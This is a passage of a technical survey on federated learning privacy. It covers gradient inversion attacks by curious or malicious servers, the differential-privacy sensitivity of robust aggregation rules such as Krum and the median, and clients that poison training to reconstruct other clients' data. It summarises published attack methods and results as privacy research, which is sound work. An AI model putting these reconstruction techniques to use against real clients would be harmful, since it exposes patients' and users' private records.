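Zhu, Liu and Han introduced this search in 2019 in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*. They used batches of at most eight small images, a small network and starting weights drawn from an unusually wide range. In 2020, Geiping and colleagues reconstructed a single ImageNet photograph from a much deeper network, partly by comparing the directions of the two gradients and ignoring their lengths. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) identified two strong assumptions implicit in Geiping's attack: that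 the server knows the labels, and the averages and variances the client's normalisation layers computed on the private batch.

Researchers disagree about why the search so often fails. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) proved in *SoK* that if a model has fewer weights than the batch has numbers, some other batch produces the same gradient, so the server cannot know which batch is real. But models usually have far more weights than a batch has numbers. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, give the example of a ten-layer network for handwritten digits with 4.9 million weights, while a batch of 128 digits has about 100,000 pixels. They argue that the real data are then very probably the only exact solution, and that earlier attacks failed because their searches stalled before reaching it. Their attack, FedLeak, matches only the largest half of the gradient's entries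 and damps steps that would overshoot.

Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, measured how the mismatch between gradients changed along the straight line from an uninformed guess to the true image. They found two kinds of failure. In some models, moving towards the true image reduced the mismatch no more than moving in a random direction did. In others, the mismatch indicated the direction of the true image only close to it, and even there did not fully determine the image. A better search would help little in the first kind of model.

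The division in the previous part can also narrow the search. Each ratio from a fully connected layer is a mixture of the batch's inputs, so the ratios together show which combinations are possible. Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, restrict the search to those combinations and get substantially better reconstructions in certain settings.

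An attack can also narrow its search to images that a generative network can produce. The results look sharp, but that can be misleading. In *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the client's gradient with random noise and gave the attack only the correct labels. It still produced convincing images of the right kind of object. The images came from the generator's training data and the label, with almost nothing from the update. A reconstruction is evidence of a leak only if it shows something specific to the client's record.

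### When the server also alters the model

A malicious server chooses the weights that clients train on, so it can separate individual records deliberately instead of relying on chance. In the attack *Robbing the Fed*, which Guo and colleagues reproduced, the server inserts an extra layer at the front of the model. Every neuron in that layer measures the same property of an image, such as its brightness, but switches on at a different threshold. The gradients of two neighbouring neurons differ only because of the images whose brightness lies between their thresholds. If there is exactly one such image, the server can recover it by dividing the difference in the neurons' weight gradients by the difference in their bias gradients. With 1,000 thresholds and batches of 64, Guo and colleagues recovered 60 of 64 CIFAR-10 images and 61 of 64 ImageNet photographs.

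An extra layer is easy to notice. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a fully connected network's existing first layer, and the server changes only the weights and biases. Over several rounds, the server moves the thresholds closer together wherever several records still share an interval.

Diana and colleagues also show how the server can tell a real record from a mixture of several, which matters most for tabular data. A person can usually spot a mixture of two photographs, but a mixture of two census records looks like another plausible record, so earlier attackers could not tell which of their reconstructions were real. In their attack, the server changes the last layer between rounds, which changes how strongly each record contributes to the gradients. Suppose only the record (2, 5) lies between two thresholds. The difference in weight gradients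 might then be 0.3 × (2, 5) = (0.6, 1.5) in one round and 0.2 × (2, 5) = (0.4, 1.0) in the next. Both point in the same direction because only one record contributes. If (4, 1) lies there too, the server might get (1.0, 1.6) and then (1.6, 1.3), which point in different directions, so it divides the interval again. Diana and colleagues prove that a general form of this test is correct with probability 1 if the records in the interval are linearly independent.

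In one test of the attack, a client trained a network with 1,000 first-layer neurons to predict income from 2,048 US census records, computing one gradient per round over all of them. The server recovered every record after 11 rounds and confirmed them all by the twelfth, with no false reconstructions. The best earlier attack needed 20 rounds, even when the server knew how close together the records lay. After four rounds, that earlier attack had produced nearly 1,000 correct records and about 430 false ones, with no way to tell them apart. On smartphone motion data, rounding errors kept both attacks from recovering the full dataset.

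How much these results matter depends on whether clients inspect what the server sends them. Du and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both consider malicious attacks impractical because clients can detect them. *TIGER* (2026), which inverts the gradients of language models under an honest-but-curious server, describes such attacks as stronger but possibly detectable when clients can audit the model. Diana and colleagues assume that clients use the weights without checking them. Their attack leaves the model's structure intact and can give the later layers realistic-looking values, but every neuron in the first layer has identical weights, which even a simple check would catch. The clients' software would have to include that check, because a robust aggregation rule examines only what clients send to the server.

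### How well the attacks work under realistic training

Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would be readmitted. Sweden's data-protection authority reviewed the project and concluded that the clients' weights might contain sensitive information that gradient inversion could expose. According to Valadi and colleagues, the project was not extended as a result. They add that the Swedish authorities have since become more favourable to federated learning, provided each project assesses its risks.

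Most evidence for doubting reconstruction concerns images and an honest-but-curious server. Du and colleagues conclude that gradient inversion is "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". In one test, a client trained on all four of its CIFAR-10 images at once for one or more local steps. The researchers scored the reconstructions by LPIPS, which uses a neural network to measure how different two images look and is 0 for identical images. They treated anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable. The score was 0.019 after one step, 0.123 after two and 0.252 after eight. An attack that searched only among images a generator could produce worked for slightly longer, scoring 0.095 after two steps and 0.155 after four.

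Local steps make reconstruction harder because the server sees only the starting and final weights. Treating the change as one gradient ignores that the client computed each later gradient at different weights. Du and colleagues also found that the attacks worked best in the early rounds of training and on batches of fewer than 30 images, each smaller than 64 × 64 pixels. For one of the nine networks they tested, the reconstructions became useless after about 15 of 100 rounds. Even fairly good reconstructions lost private detail, such as the time shown on a clock whose outline was still visible.

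Guo and colleagues ran Geiping's attack on clients that trained on CIFAR-100 images for one to five passes before sending an update. They scored the reconstructed images by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), where higher is better. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a PSNR of 20 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1 per pixel, 15 to 0.18, and 10 to 0.32. When the server knew the client's learning rate, batch size and number of passes and could simulate its training, PSNR ranged from 11.5 to 15.2. When the server treated the update as a single gradient, PSNR ranged from 10.5 to 11.6.

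Valadi and colleagues reach the strongest conclusion against reconstruction. They gave the server the correct labels and a stronger attack than earlier ones, and still judged reconstruction improbable in modern image models, even when an update came from a single image. Three object detectors also resisted the attack when clients trained in the usual way, but one became vulnerable when clients froze the statistics in its normalisation layers. Their conclusion does not cover malicious servers or attacks that search with a generator, and the paper leaves open whether it applies to data other than images.

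Fan and colleagues tested the same kind of server under conditions taken from practice. They surveyed federated learning studies and industrial software and found that clients typically use batches of 16 to 64, and most often send either a single gradient or the result of one pass over their data. They simulated 100 clients and attacked at the start of training and at five later points, up to round 10,000. The clients began from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which makes inversion harder than random starting weights do. The table gives FedLeak's PSNR when clients sent a single gradient.

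| Data | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 23.1 | 21.3 | 19.8 |
| ImageNet photographs | 20.1 | 19.1 | 19.0 |
| Skin lesions | 23.4 | 22.5 | 22.2 |
| Lung and colon tissue | 18.4 | 17.7 | 16.1 |

On CIFAR-10 with a batch of 16, three older attacks reached a PSNR between 9.9 and 11.3. Fan and colleagues consider nearly all images recognisable at a PSNR of 20 or more, most at 15 to 20, and only a small portion at 10 to 15.

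Fan and colleagues then tested FedLeak on a harder version of their hardest case. Each client held 200 tissue images and made one full pass in batches of 16, which takes 12 local steps. PSNR fell from 18.4 for a single step to 15.6 for four and 13.6 for twelve. Three volunteers judged whether each reconstruction showed the same thing as the original, and 20.4% did. The strongest rival attack, which also had access to data resembling the clients', reached 0.35%. FedLeak took about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card. The scoring favours the attack in one way, because Fan and colleagues compared each original with the reconstruction that resembled it most, which a real attacker could not do.

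Clients with unusual data, whom robust rules tend to filter out, were no safer in these tests. With batches of 32 tissue images, PSNR was 18.8 for clients with only one tissue type and 17.7 for clients with all five. Guo and colleagues found the opposite for Geiping's attack, which did worse when many images in a batch had the same label, because those images had very similar gradients.

The two sides also judge success differently. FedLeak's tissue reconstructions after 12 local steps had an average LPIPS of 0.34, more than three times the level at which Du and colleagues call an image unrecognisable, yet volunteers recognised a fifth of them. The datasets differ, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but a threshold that works for tiny photographs evidently does not work for larger medical images. An average score also hides that some patients may be exposed while others are not.

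Results on network depth also appear to conflict. Guo and colleagues found that deeper networks resisted Geiping's attack better, and they suggest that the attack's search gets stuck more easily in them. With FedLeak, going from 10 to 34 layers raised PSNR by 1.2 for batches of 32 and by 1.9 for batches of 64. Both results make sense if a deeper network's update contains more information about the data but requires a better search to extract it. Measurements with an older attack may therefore understate the risk from a newer one.

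Defences that stop some attacks with little loss of accuracy may not work as well against others. Du and colleagues found that rounding each gradient entry to two bits stopped the attacks they tested and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 by at most 5%. But when Fan and colleagues tested rounding against FedLeak on tissue images, it lowered the attack's PSNR below 10 only at a setting that reduced the model's accuracy to 10%. Running twelve local steps gave a better tradeoff, lowering PSNR by about five points while accuracy fell from about 90% to 85%.

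Several attacks from late 2026 deal with local steps directly. *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (2026) treats the update as the accumulated effect of gradients along a path from the starting weights to the final ones, and approximates that path with several points instead of one. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) attacks clients that fine-tune a large image model by training and sending only a small set of added weights. Guo and colleagues had found that such clients leaked small images but not large ones. The newer study gave each client 16 CIFAR-10 images and between two and eight local steps. One of its attacks, which used added cues about where each part of the image belongs, improved as the number of steps grew. This shows that more local steps do not always make reconstruction harder, though a hospital's dataset would be much larger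 than 16 tiny images.

The Swedish hospitals' model used tables of patient data, and the evidence of leakage is stronger for tables. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's passive attack recovered 64 complete records from one gradient. Diana and colleagues also tested their malicious server on a client that held 1,024 census records and took local training steps. The table shows how many records the server recovered exactly after 30 rounds.

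| Passes over the data per round | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 560 | 803 | 804 |
| 2 | 419 | 647 | 863 |
| 3 | 324 | 521 | 761 |
| 5 | 259 | 403 | 547 |

The server still recovered a quarter of the client's records after the client trained for five passes in batches of 128, or 40 local steps. Its test for genuine records was no longer perfect because the weights changed during local training, but false reconstructions stayed below a fifth of the total in most settings. The client's learning rate was only 0.0001, as in Fan and colleagues' tests. Such a small rate keeps the weights close to where they started, so the update resembles a single gradient. Clients that take larger steps would probably leak less. The attack also requires the same client to take part in many rounds, which is normal in a federation of hospitals but unusual among millions of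 phones.

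## How much one client's data shows in the aggregated model

If the server is trustworthy and publishes only the new model, what other clients and outsiders can learn about a client depends on how much that client's data can change the model.

### Sensitivity and noise

A rule's sensitivity, the furthest its output can move when one honest client's update changes, has a limit only if the updates do. Each client therefore first scales down any update longer than a cap $C$, leaving its direction unchanged. Xiang and colleagues define sensitivity for a federation with Byzantine clients as

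$$\mathrm{sens}(R)=\max\;\bigl\lVert R(x_1,\dots,x_i,\dots,x_n)-R(x_1,\dots,x_i',\dots,x_n)\bigr\rVert ,$$

where client $i$ is honest and changes its update from $x_i$ to $x_i'$. The maximum covers every choice of up to $f$ Byzantine clients, everything they might send, and all honest updates of length at most $C$. The Byzantine updates are the same on both sides, but they still matter, because an attacker can choose them so that the output hinges on one honest client.

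To give differential privacy, the server adds random noise from a bell curve to each of the $d$ numbers in the rule's output. Changing one client's data shifts the centre of the curve by at most the sensitivity. The wider the curve is compared with that shift, the stronger the guarantee. Xiang and colleagues show that over $T$ rounds a standard deviation of

$$\sigma=\frac{2\,\mathrm{sens}(R)\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

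is enough, provided $\varepsilon\le 8\ln(1/\delta)$. Doubling a rule's sensitivity therefore doubles the noise.

### Comparing the rules

The sensitivity of the plain average is $2C/n$, because two updates of length $C$ that point in opposite directions are $2C$ apart, and averaging divides that difference by $n$.

One client can change the trimmed mean by at most $2C/(n-2f)$. In the earlier five-client example, the values for one weight are −20, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, and $f=1$. If the client that sent 1.0 sends 1.3 instead, the rule averages 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3 rather than 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The output rises from 1.0 to 1.1, which is a third of the change in the client's value. A plain average would have risen by a fifth of that change. If the client sends more than 1.3, the output stays at 1.1 because the rule discards that client's value. So in each coordinate, the output changes by at most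 $1/(n-2f)$ of the change in the client's value, whatever the other clients send.

The sensitivity of Krum and the geometric median is $2C$ regardless of the number of clients. If every input has length at most $C$, both rules return a vector no longer than $C$, so two outputs differ by at most $2C$. The server has to enforce the cap on Byzantine updates itself.

The table applies these formulas to the experiments of Xiang and colleagues, which ran for 800 rounds with 1,000 clients, 250 of them Byzantine, and $\delta=10^{-4}$. The noise column uses $\varepsilon=8$, for which the formula gives noise of about 30 times the sensitivity.

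| Rule | Sensitivity | With $n=1{,}000$, $f=250$ | Noise on each weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | $2C/n$ | $0.002C$ | $0.06C$ |
| Trimmed mean | $2C/(n-2f)$ | $0.004C$ | $0.12C$ |
| Geometric median | $2C$ | $2C$ | $61C$ |
| Krum | $2C$ | $2C$ | $61C$ |

Krum needs a thousand times as much noise as the average and 500 times as much as the trimmed mean. An honest update has length at most $C$, so no entry can exceed $C$, and noise of $61C$ on every weight would overwhelm the update. Even the average's $0.06C$ is large compared with a typical entry. But the server draws new noise in every round, so much of the noise cancels over a long run, while honest updates tend to keep pointing in similar directions.

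The trimmed mean's advantage shrinks as the server prepares for more attackers. With $f=400$, its sensitivity is $0.01C$, five times the average's. With $f=499$, only two values per coordinate remain after trimming, and the sensitivity is $C$.

Centred clipping takes updates that lie further than $\tau$ from a reference point and pulls them back to that distance. It has low sensitivity, because one client can move the output by at most $2\tau/n$. If the honest updates are already capped at $C$ and the reference point is the last published aggregate, the limit is also at most $2C/n$, as for the average, because pulling two updates towards the same point in this way never moves them further apart. Xiang and colleagues consider the $2\tau/n$ limit a weakness, because people often choose a $\tau$ much larger than $C$, but under these conditions the $2C/n$ limit holds however large $\tau$ is.

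### How one client flips Krum's output

Xiang and colleagues prove Krum's value of $2C$ with an example that has five clients, one of them Byzantine. All five updates have length $C$ and lie at two opposite points, which are $+C$ and $-C$ for a single weight. Clients 1, 2 and 3 are at $+C$, and client 4 and the Byzantine client 5 are at $-C$.

Each client's Krum score here is the sum of squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. Three clients are at $+C$ and two are at $-C$. A client at $+C$ has two neighbours at the same point, so its score is 0. A client at $-C$ has one neighbour at the same point and the next at distance $2C$, so its score is $4C^2$. Krum returns the update with the lowest score, which is $+C$. If client 1's data changes and its update moves from $+C$ to $-C$, three clients are at $-C$ and two are at $+C$. The scores swap and Krum returns $-C$, so the change in one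 honest client's data has moved the output by $2C$.

The proof uses a version of Krum that counts the $n-f$ nearest updates, including the client's own, but the outcome is the same. The example also shows why the definition covers the worst Byzantine updates. If client 5 had been at $+C$, client 1's move would have reduced the number of updates at $+C$ from four of the five to three, and Krum would have returned $+C$ both times.

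The same five updates give the largest possible change for the other rules too.

| Rule | Output before | Output after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | $0.2C$ | $-0.2C$ | $0.4C$ |
| Trimmed mean, $f=1$ | $0.33C$ | $-0.33C$ | $0.67C$ |
| Coordinate-wise median | $C$ | $-C$ | $2C$ |
| Geometric median | $C$ | $-C$ | $2C$ |
| Krum | $C$ | $-C$ | $2C$ |

Adding clients does not limit how far one client can move Krum's output. With 501 clients at $+C$ and 500 at $-C$, the output still flips if one client moves from $+C$ to $-C$. Averaging doesn't help much either if the server first selects which updates to average. Suppose $f=250$ and the server uses Multi-Krum to average the 751 updates with the lowest scores. Before the move, it averages all 501 updates at $+C$ with 250 of those at $-C$, which gives $0.33C$. After the move, it averages all 501 at $-C$ with 250 at $+C$, which gives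 $-0.33C$. One client has changed the output by two thirds of $C$, compared with $0.002C$ for the plain average.

### Recovering the update that Krum selects

Krum also exposes the selected client more directly. The server applies that client's update without averaging it with others, so anyone who holds two successive models can recover it by subtraction. If clients send changes in weights, $w_{t+1}-w_t=\Delta_k$, where $k$ is the selected client. If they send gradients, $w_t-w_{t+1}=\eta g_k$. The recipient may not know the learning rate $\eta$, but recovering a record from a fully connected layer requires only the ratio of two gradients, in which $\eta$ cancels.

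Every client that took part in both rounds can then run any attack that needs only one client's update, even though the server kept all the updates secret. With a plain average over 1,000 clients, the same subtraction gives the mean of their updates.

When clients train for several local steps, a single published model can be enough to reveal something about one client's data. The old weights plus $\Delta_k$ are the weights that client $k$ ended with, so Krum publishes that client's own trained model. *Robust Federated Learning for execution time-based device model identification under label-flipping attack* (2021) describes several organisations that trained a shared model to identify device types from code execution times, each with data on only some types. Krum selected the same organisation's model in every configuration. Accuracy stayed at 69.0% however much the attackers poisoned, and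 the shared model recognised only device types 0 and 2. Anyone able to query it could have worked out which types that organisation held.

The recipients are not told whose update Krum selected, but in a small federation they may be able to guess, especially if Krum repeatedly selects one client, as it did in Malkani's breast-cancer runs. Noise matched to Krum's sensitivity would hide the selected update, but at $61C$ per weight it would ruin the model.

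### The coordinate-wise median

Gu, Li and Xiong (2023), who combine differential privacy with centred clipping in *DP-BREM*, compare the average and the median of the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. If any one number may change by at most 1, the average can change by only 0.2, while the median can change by 1, as when the 5 becomes a 4. With more numbers, the average's sensitivity falls and the median's stays the same.

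For an update with $d$ entries instead of one, Xiang and colleagues give the median's sensitivity as $2C\sqrt d$, but this is only an upper bound, and the true value does not grow with $d$. For the image classifier with 1,663,370 weights mentioned at the start, the bound is about 1,290 times Krum's sensitivity. If it were the true value, the median would be by far the worst of these rules.

Suppose each of the $n$ inputs has length at most $C$. In each coordinate, at least half of the entries are at least as large in absolute value as the median. For example, if the median is positive, at least half of the entries are at or above it. Squaring and adding over all coordinates shows that the inputs' squared lengths sum to at least $n/2$ times the median's squared length. That sum is at most $nC^2$, so the median's length is at most $\sqrt2\,C\approx1.41C$. Two such medians are therefore at most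 $2.83C$ apart, however many weights the model has.

The argument for the trimmed mean gives the median's exact sensitivity, which is $2C$ when $n$ is odd and $C$ when $n$ is even. For odd $n$, the median is a trimmed mean that keeps one value per coordinate, so each coordinate moves no further than the changed client's entry does. The median as a whole therefore moves no further than that client's update, which moves at most $2C$, and the five-client example reaches this limit. For even $n$, the median averages the two middle values, which halves the limit. Unlike the bound of $2.83C$, these values hold even if Byzantine updates exceed the cap. With 1,000 clients, the median needs half as much noise as Krum but 500 times as much as the average.

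### Why a robust rule can be more sensitive than an average

Robust rules limit the influence of bad clients, but they can give one honest client more influence than an average does. This is possible because robustness and sensitivity guarantees limit different distances. Robustness limits how far the output is from the honest average for any one set of updates, while a sensitivity bound limits how far apart the outputs are for two sets of updates that differ in one honest client.

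In the five-client example, the honest average is $0.5C$ before client 1 moves and 0 afterwards, while Krum returns $C$ and then $-C$. Krum's squared error is $0.25C^2$ before the move, a third of the honest spread of $0.75C^2$, and $C^2$ after it, equal to the new spread. For this version of Krum, Allouah and colleagues proved a guarantee with $\kappa=6\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$, which allows a squared error of up to eight times the spread here. Both outputs are well within that guarantee, although they are $2C$ apart.

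A rule's $\kappa$ is a poor guide to its sensitivity. With 1,000 clients and 250 attackers, the proven $\kappa$ for Krum is 9, twice the trimmed mean's 4.5, but their sensitivities differ by a factor of 500.

Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, split the change in the output into three parts. Write $X$ and $X'$ for the two sets of updates and $\bar x$ and $\bar x'$ for their honest averages. Then

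$$\lVert R(X)-R(X')\rVert\;\le\;\lVert R(X)-\bar x\rVert+\lVert\bar x-\bar x'\rVert+\lVert\bar x'-R(X')\rVert .$$

The middle part is at most $2C/(n-f)$ and shrinks as more clients join. The other two parts are the rule's errors on the two sets. Robustness limits the size of each error but not its direction, so the errors can point in opposite directions, as in the Krum example.

Boudou and colleagues use this inequality to bound how much replacing one training record can change the finished model's loss on any example. For convex losses, with a closely related definition of $\kappa$ and $m$ records per client, the bound is

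$$2\eta C^2T\left(\sqrt{\kappa}+\frac{1}{(n-f)\,m}\right).$$

With 1,000 clients, 250 attackers and 100 records per client, the fraction is 1/75,000, while $\sqrt\kappa$ is at least 0.71 for any aggregation rule. More records per client would reduce the fraction but not $\sqrt\kappa$.

This is an upper bound, so it does not show that one record can have such a large effect. Boudou and colleagues construct a case where it does, for a rule called SMEA that averages the $n-f$ updates that are closest together. Suppose there are $n=9$ clients, of which $f=3$ are Byzantine. Three honest clients send $C$, the other three send $-C$, and the Byzantine clients send $2C$. The six closest values are the three at $2C$ and the three at $C$, so the output is $1.5C$. Now suppose one record changes at an honest client that sent $C$, which makes its update slightly smaller. The Byzantine clients see this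 and send an enormous number instead. The rule then discards their updates and returns the honest average, which is almost 0.

This construction requires at least a third of the clients to be Byzantine. They must also be able to read the honest clients' updates, which Xiang and colleagues rule out. An attacker who can already read the updates would gain little from studying the model. The construction is therefore more relevant to how well a model trained under attack will perform on new data than to what the published model reveals.

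According to *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (Kothari, Manurangsi and Velingker, 2021), a robust method has to withstand outliers, but privacy also requires that the output barely depend on any one ordinary input. The client that flipped Krum's output was an ordinary, honest one, and it was in the majority until its update changed.

### Building privacy out of robustness

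Clients' updates rarely split almost evenly between opposite values. If 1,001 clients send similar values for a weight, changing one client's value moves the median only to a neighbouring value. Robust statistics usually requires stability only around well-behaved data, but differential privacy has to hold for every dataset, as *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou, 2023) emphasises. Noise scaled to the worst-case sensitivity is therefore far larger than typical data would require.

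Asi and colleagues avoid this by choosing the output at random instead of adding noise to it. For each candidate output $t$, let $k(t)$ be the smallest number of inputs that would have to change for the robust rule to return $t$. Their mechanism picks $t$ with probability proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon k(t)/2}$. Changing one input changes each $k(t)$ by at most one, so the probability of any output changes by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, which is differential privacy with $\delta=0$. The result is accurate because the rule is robust. For the median of 1,001 values, an output beyond all of them would require 501 changes, so with $\varepsilon=1$ its weight is about $e^{-250}$ times the true median's.

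The method of Asi and colleagues works well for a handful of numbers but not for a large model. The number of bad candidates grows exponentially with the number of weights $d$, so together they can be more likely to be chosen than the few good ones. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the method needs a robust rule that tolerates corruption in a share $d/(n\varepsilon)$ of its inputs, where $n$ is the number of clients and $\varepsilon$ is the privacy parameter. With 1,663,370 weights, 1,000 clients and $\varepsilon=1$, that share would be more than 1,600, but no rule tolerates more than a half.

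The conversion preserves a rule's accuracy, but it can also make the rule much slower, because $k(t)$ can take very long to compute. *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar conversion that runs in polynomial time for some problems, including estimating the mean of high-dimensional Gaussian data. Asi and colleagues' accuracy guarantee assumes that all inputs come from one well-behaved distribution, which is not true of updates from clients with very different data.

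## Clients that poison training to learn about other clients' data

A client receives each shared model it trains on and helps produce the next one, so it can change the training to make later models reveal more about other clients' data. A robust rule limits how much the attacker's update can change the model. But it also changes how the server combines the honest updates, which can make them easier to reconstruct.

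### What an honest client learns from two models

The difference between two successive models is the combined update. A client can invert it as a curious server inverts a single client's update, but this is harder because the combined update mixes many more records.

*Federated Learning Nodes Can Reconstruct Peers' Image Data* (Wilson, 2025) tested such an attack on ImageNet photographs. Each client trained for three local steps on 16 images, and the attacker used the update from the first round. The attacker treated all the clients as one large client and tried to reconstruct all their images at once, which meant 128 images with eight clients. The reconstructed images were recognisable with two, four and eight clients, though their quality fell as the number of clients rose. With 16 clients, some images were still reconstructed well, while others were distorted.

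The attacker has to know or guess the learning rate and the total number of images. A client, unlike a server, can test its guesses by checking whether the search recovers the client's own images, which contributed to the update.

Wilson also sharpened the results with generative image models, so some of the fine detail may come from those models and not from the clients' data.

*Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (2022) tested an attack on clients that train longer locally. Each client trained on 50 images of handwritten characters for ten epochs, and the attack recovered about 30% of the images from the average of four clients' updates. The attack was given the number of images of each character that each client held, which a real attacker would have to infer. Both attacks weaken as more clients join, so they are a greater threat to a handful of hospitals than to thousands of phones training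 in the same round.

Secure aggregation hides updates from the server but does not stop a curious client, because the attack needs only the new model, which every client must be able to read to continue training. Wilson adds that a server that sees only the sum of the updates could run the same attack.

### Poisoning in order to spy

Yue and colleagues define the maliciously curious client as one that sends manipulated updates to reconstruct other clients' data. Their threat model has one such client, which does not collude with anyone. It knows the model, the number of clients and the batch size, but it cannot see the other clients' data or updates. The server is trustworthy and may use a robust aggregation rule, and honest clients may add noise to what they send. An attacker that the server excludes may rejoin under another identity.

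The June 2025 paper claims to be the first analysis of this threat. However, *Client-side Gradient Inversion Against Federated Learning from Poisoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) had already described a client that poisons the shared model to reconstruct other clients' images.

Poisoning can help the attacker because a model's gradient is usually larger on records it handles badly. If poisoning stops the model from improving, honest clients keep sending large gradients, and Wilson found that larger gradients are easier to invert.

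### What happened under poisoning and robust rules

Yue and colleagues simulated ten clients that took part in every round. Each client took five local training steps on batches of 100 images, and most of its images came from only a few of the ten classes. The clients trained LeNet-5, a small network from the 1990s, on handwritten digits (MNIST) or grayscale images of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). The attacker did not know the server's aggregation rule, so it imitated several, including the average, the median and Krum, and kept the one that best explained the update. The researchers measured reconstruction error as the root-mean-square difference per pixel (RMSE), so a lower error means a closer copy.

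When the attacker only listened, the error generally rose as training went on. The attacker then tried three kinds of poisoning: sending random noise, reversing the sign of its update, and planting a backdoor by training on altered, mislabelled images. All three lowered the error. Sign flipping usually lowered it most and also damaged the model most. With plain averaging, final accuracy on MNIST was 81.4% when the attacker only listened, 68.5% with random noise, 57.3% with the backdoor and 48.1% with sign flipping.

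In the paper's experiments, a backdoor lowered the attacker's reconstruction error after ten rounds from 0.291 to 0.278 on MNIST and from 0.392 to 0.388 on Fashion-MNIST. With two other ways of choosing the model's starting weights, it lowered the error by 4 to 11%. The choice of starting weights mattered at least as much, changing a listener's error by up to 14%.

Yue and colleagues then replaced the average with one of four robust rules: Krum, the median, DnC ("divide and conquer") or FreqFed. DnC finds the direction in which the updates differ most and drops the updates furthest out along it. FreqFed groups updates by their low-frequency components and averages the largest group. The table gives the final accuracy in percent, with MNIST first and Fashion-MNIST second.

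| Attacker | Plain average | DnC | FreqFed | Median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listens only | 82.0 / 72.7 | 69.8 / 59.6 | 74.7 / 55.4 | 63.3 / 60.5 | 59.2 / 47.9 |
| Backdoor | 69.4 / 59.6 | 72.3 / 61.2 | 72.5 / 63.1 | 59.0 / 47.9 | 57.7 / 32.3 |
| Sign flipping | 49.5 / 45.6 | 58.0 / 60.9 | 67.2 / 51.2 | 62.3 / 60.4 | 53.2 / 43.1 |

With a listener, the robust rules lowered accuracy and made reconstruction easier than plain averaging did. Reconstruction also tended to become easier with the backdoor, even though DnC and FreqFed slightly improved the model in that case.

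Against sign flipping, the median raised accuracy on Fashion-MNIST from 45.6% to 60.4% and also raised the reconstruction error, so it protected both the model and the data. DnC raised accuracy by 8.5 points on MNIST and 15.3 points on Fashion-MNIST, so it would have seemed successful to a server that measured only accuracy, but the attacker could reconstruct images more closely than with no defence.

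The paper's abstract says that a misapplied defence can improve the reconstructed images by 10 to 15%, but doesn't specify the rule or dataset. If the figure refers to RMSE, that is a gain of about 0.9 to 1.4 points of PSNR. By comparison, FedLeak beat older attacks by about 12 points when it had a single client's update.

It is also unclear how much the reconstructions reveal. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a plain grey square set to the average pixel value has an RMSE of about 0.31 on MNIST and 0.35 on Fashion-MNIST. After ten rounds, the listener's error was 0.29 on MNIST and 0.39 on Fashion-MNIST, so on average its images were only slightly closer to the originals than the square on MNIST, and further away on Fashion-MNIST. Individual images can be much better than average, and Yue and colleagues show first-round examples with recognisable shapes. Still, these experiments are better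 evidence about the direction of an effect than about the danger to any one person.

### Adding noise on the client side

Yue and colleagues also had honest clients add noise to their updates at three levels, with $\varepsilon$ of 3.3, 1.7 and 1.2 for single records. More noise made reconstruction easier during the first 20 rounds, though strong noise could make it harder later in training. The noise still limits what any attack can learn about a single record, but it also slows training, which can lower the average reconstruction error over many images.

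Strong noise reduced accuracy more when the attacker also poisoned training. On Fashion-MNIST, the strongest noise level lowered accuracy from 73.4% to 59.2% when the attacker only listened, and from 58.9% to 16.5% when it also used the backdoor.

Combining the weakest noise with a robust rule sometimes helped. Under sign flipping on Fashion-MNIST, adding noise to DnC or the median made reconstruction harder than the rule alone. With a listener, however, reconstruction was still easier under these combinations than with no defence. The same was true of Krum with noise under both the backdoor and sign flipping. FreqFed with noise raised accuracy under sign flipping on MNIST from 48.5% to 64.7%, but the attacker's reconstructions were again closer to the clients' data than with no defence.

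### Why a robust rule might increase the leak

Yue and colleagues give two reasons for these results. Robust rules slow training, and less trained models leak more client data. Robust rules also combine fewer updates, so each remaining update is less diluted.

Other evidence supports each reason separately. Du and colleagues also found that reconstruction from single updates worked best early in training, and Wilson's results worsened steadily as the number of clients rose. Krum is the extreme case of combining fewer updates, since it passes on only one. The median is harder to describe this way because the value for each weight may come from a different client, so no client's update remains whole.

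The experiments cannot show how much each reason contributes, because every robust rule changed both the speed of training and the mixture of updates. Averaging updates from a random subset of clients and comparing models with the same loss could separate the two effects. The results under sign flipping suggest that their relative importance depends on the attack. If a rule removes strongly poisoned updates, the model trains better, and this can outweigh the effect of combining fewer updates.

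Yue and colleagues also prove a theorem about the attacker's error in round $k$, for clients that make one local step and may add noise of strength $\sigma$:

$$\mathrm{RMSE}_k \le \min\left\{O\!\left(\rho_0\sqrt{F(w_0)-F(w_{k+1})}+\rho_1\sigma+e_0\right),\ \frac{2v}{\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{in}}}}\right\}.$$

Here $F$ is the average loss, $e_0$ is the largest error on any image in the first round, $v$ is the length of an image as a vector, and $d_{\mathrm{in}}$ is the number of pixels. The factor $\rho_0$ grows with $\sqrt{k}$ and $\rho_1$ with $k$. The last term applies to any guess with the same length as the true image, so it contains no information about the attack.

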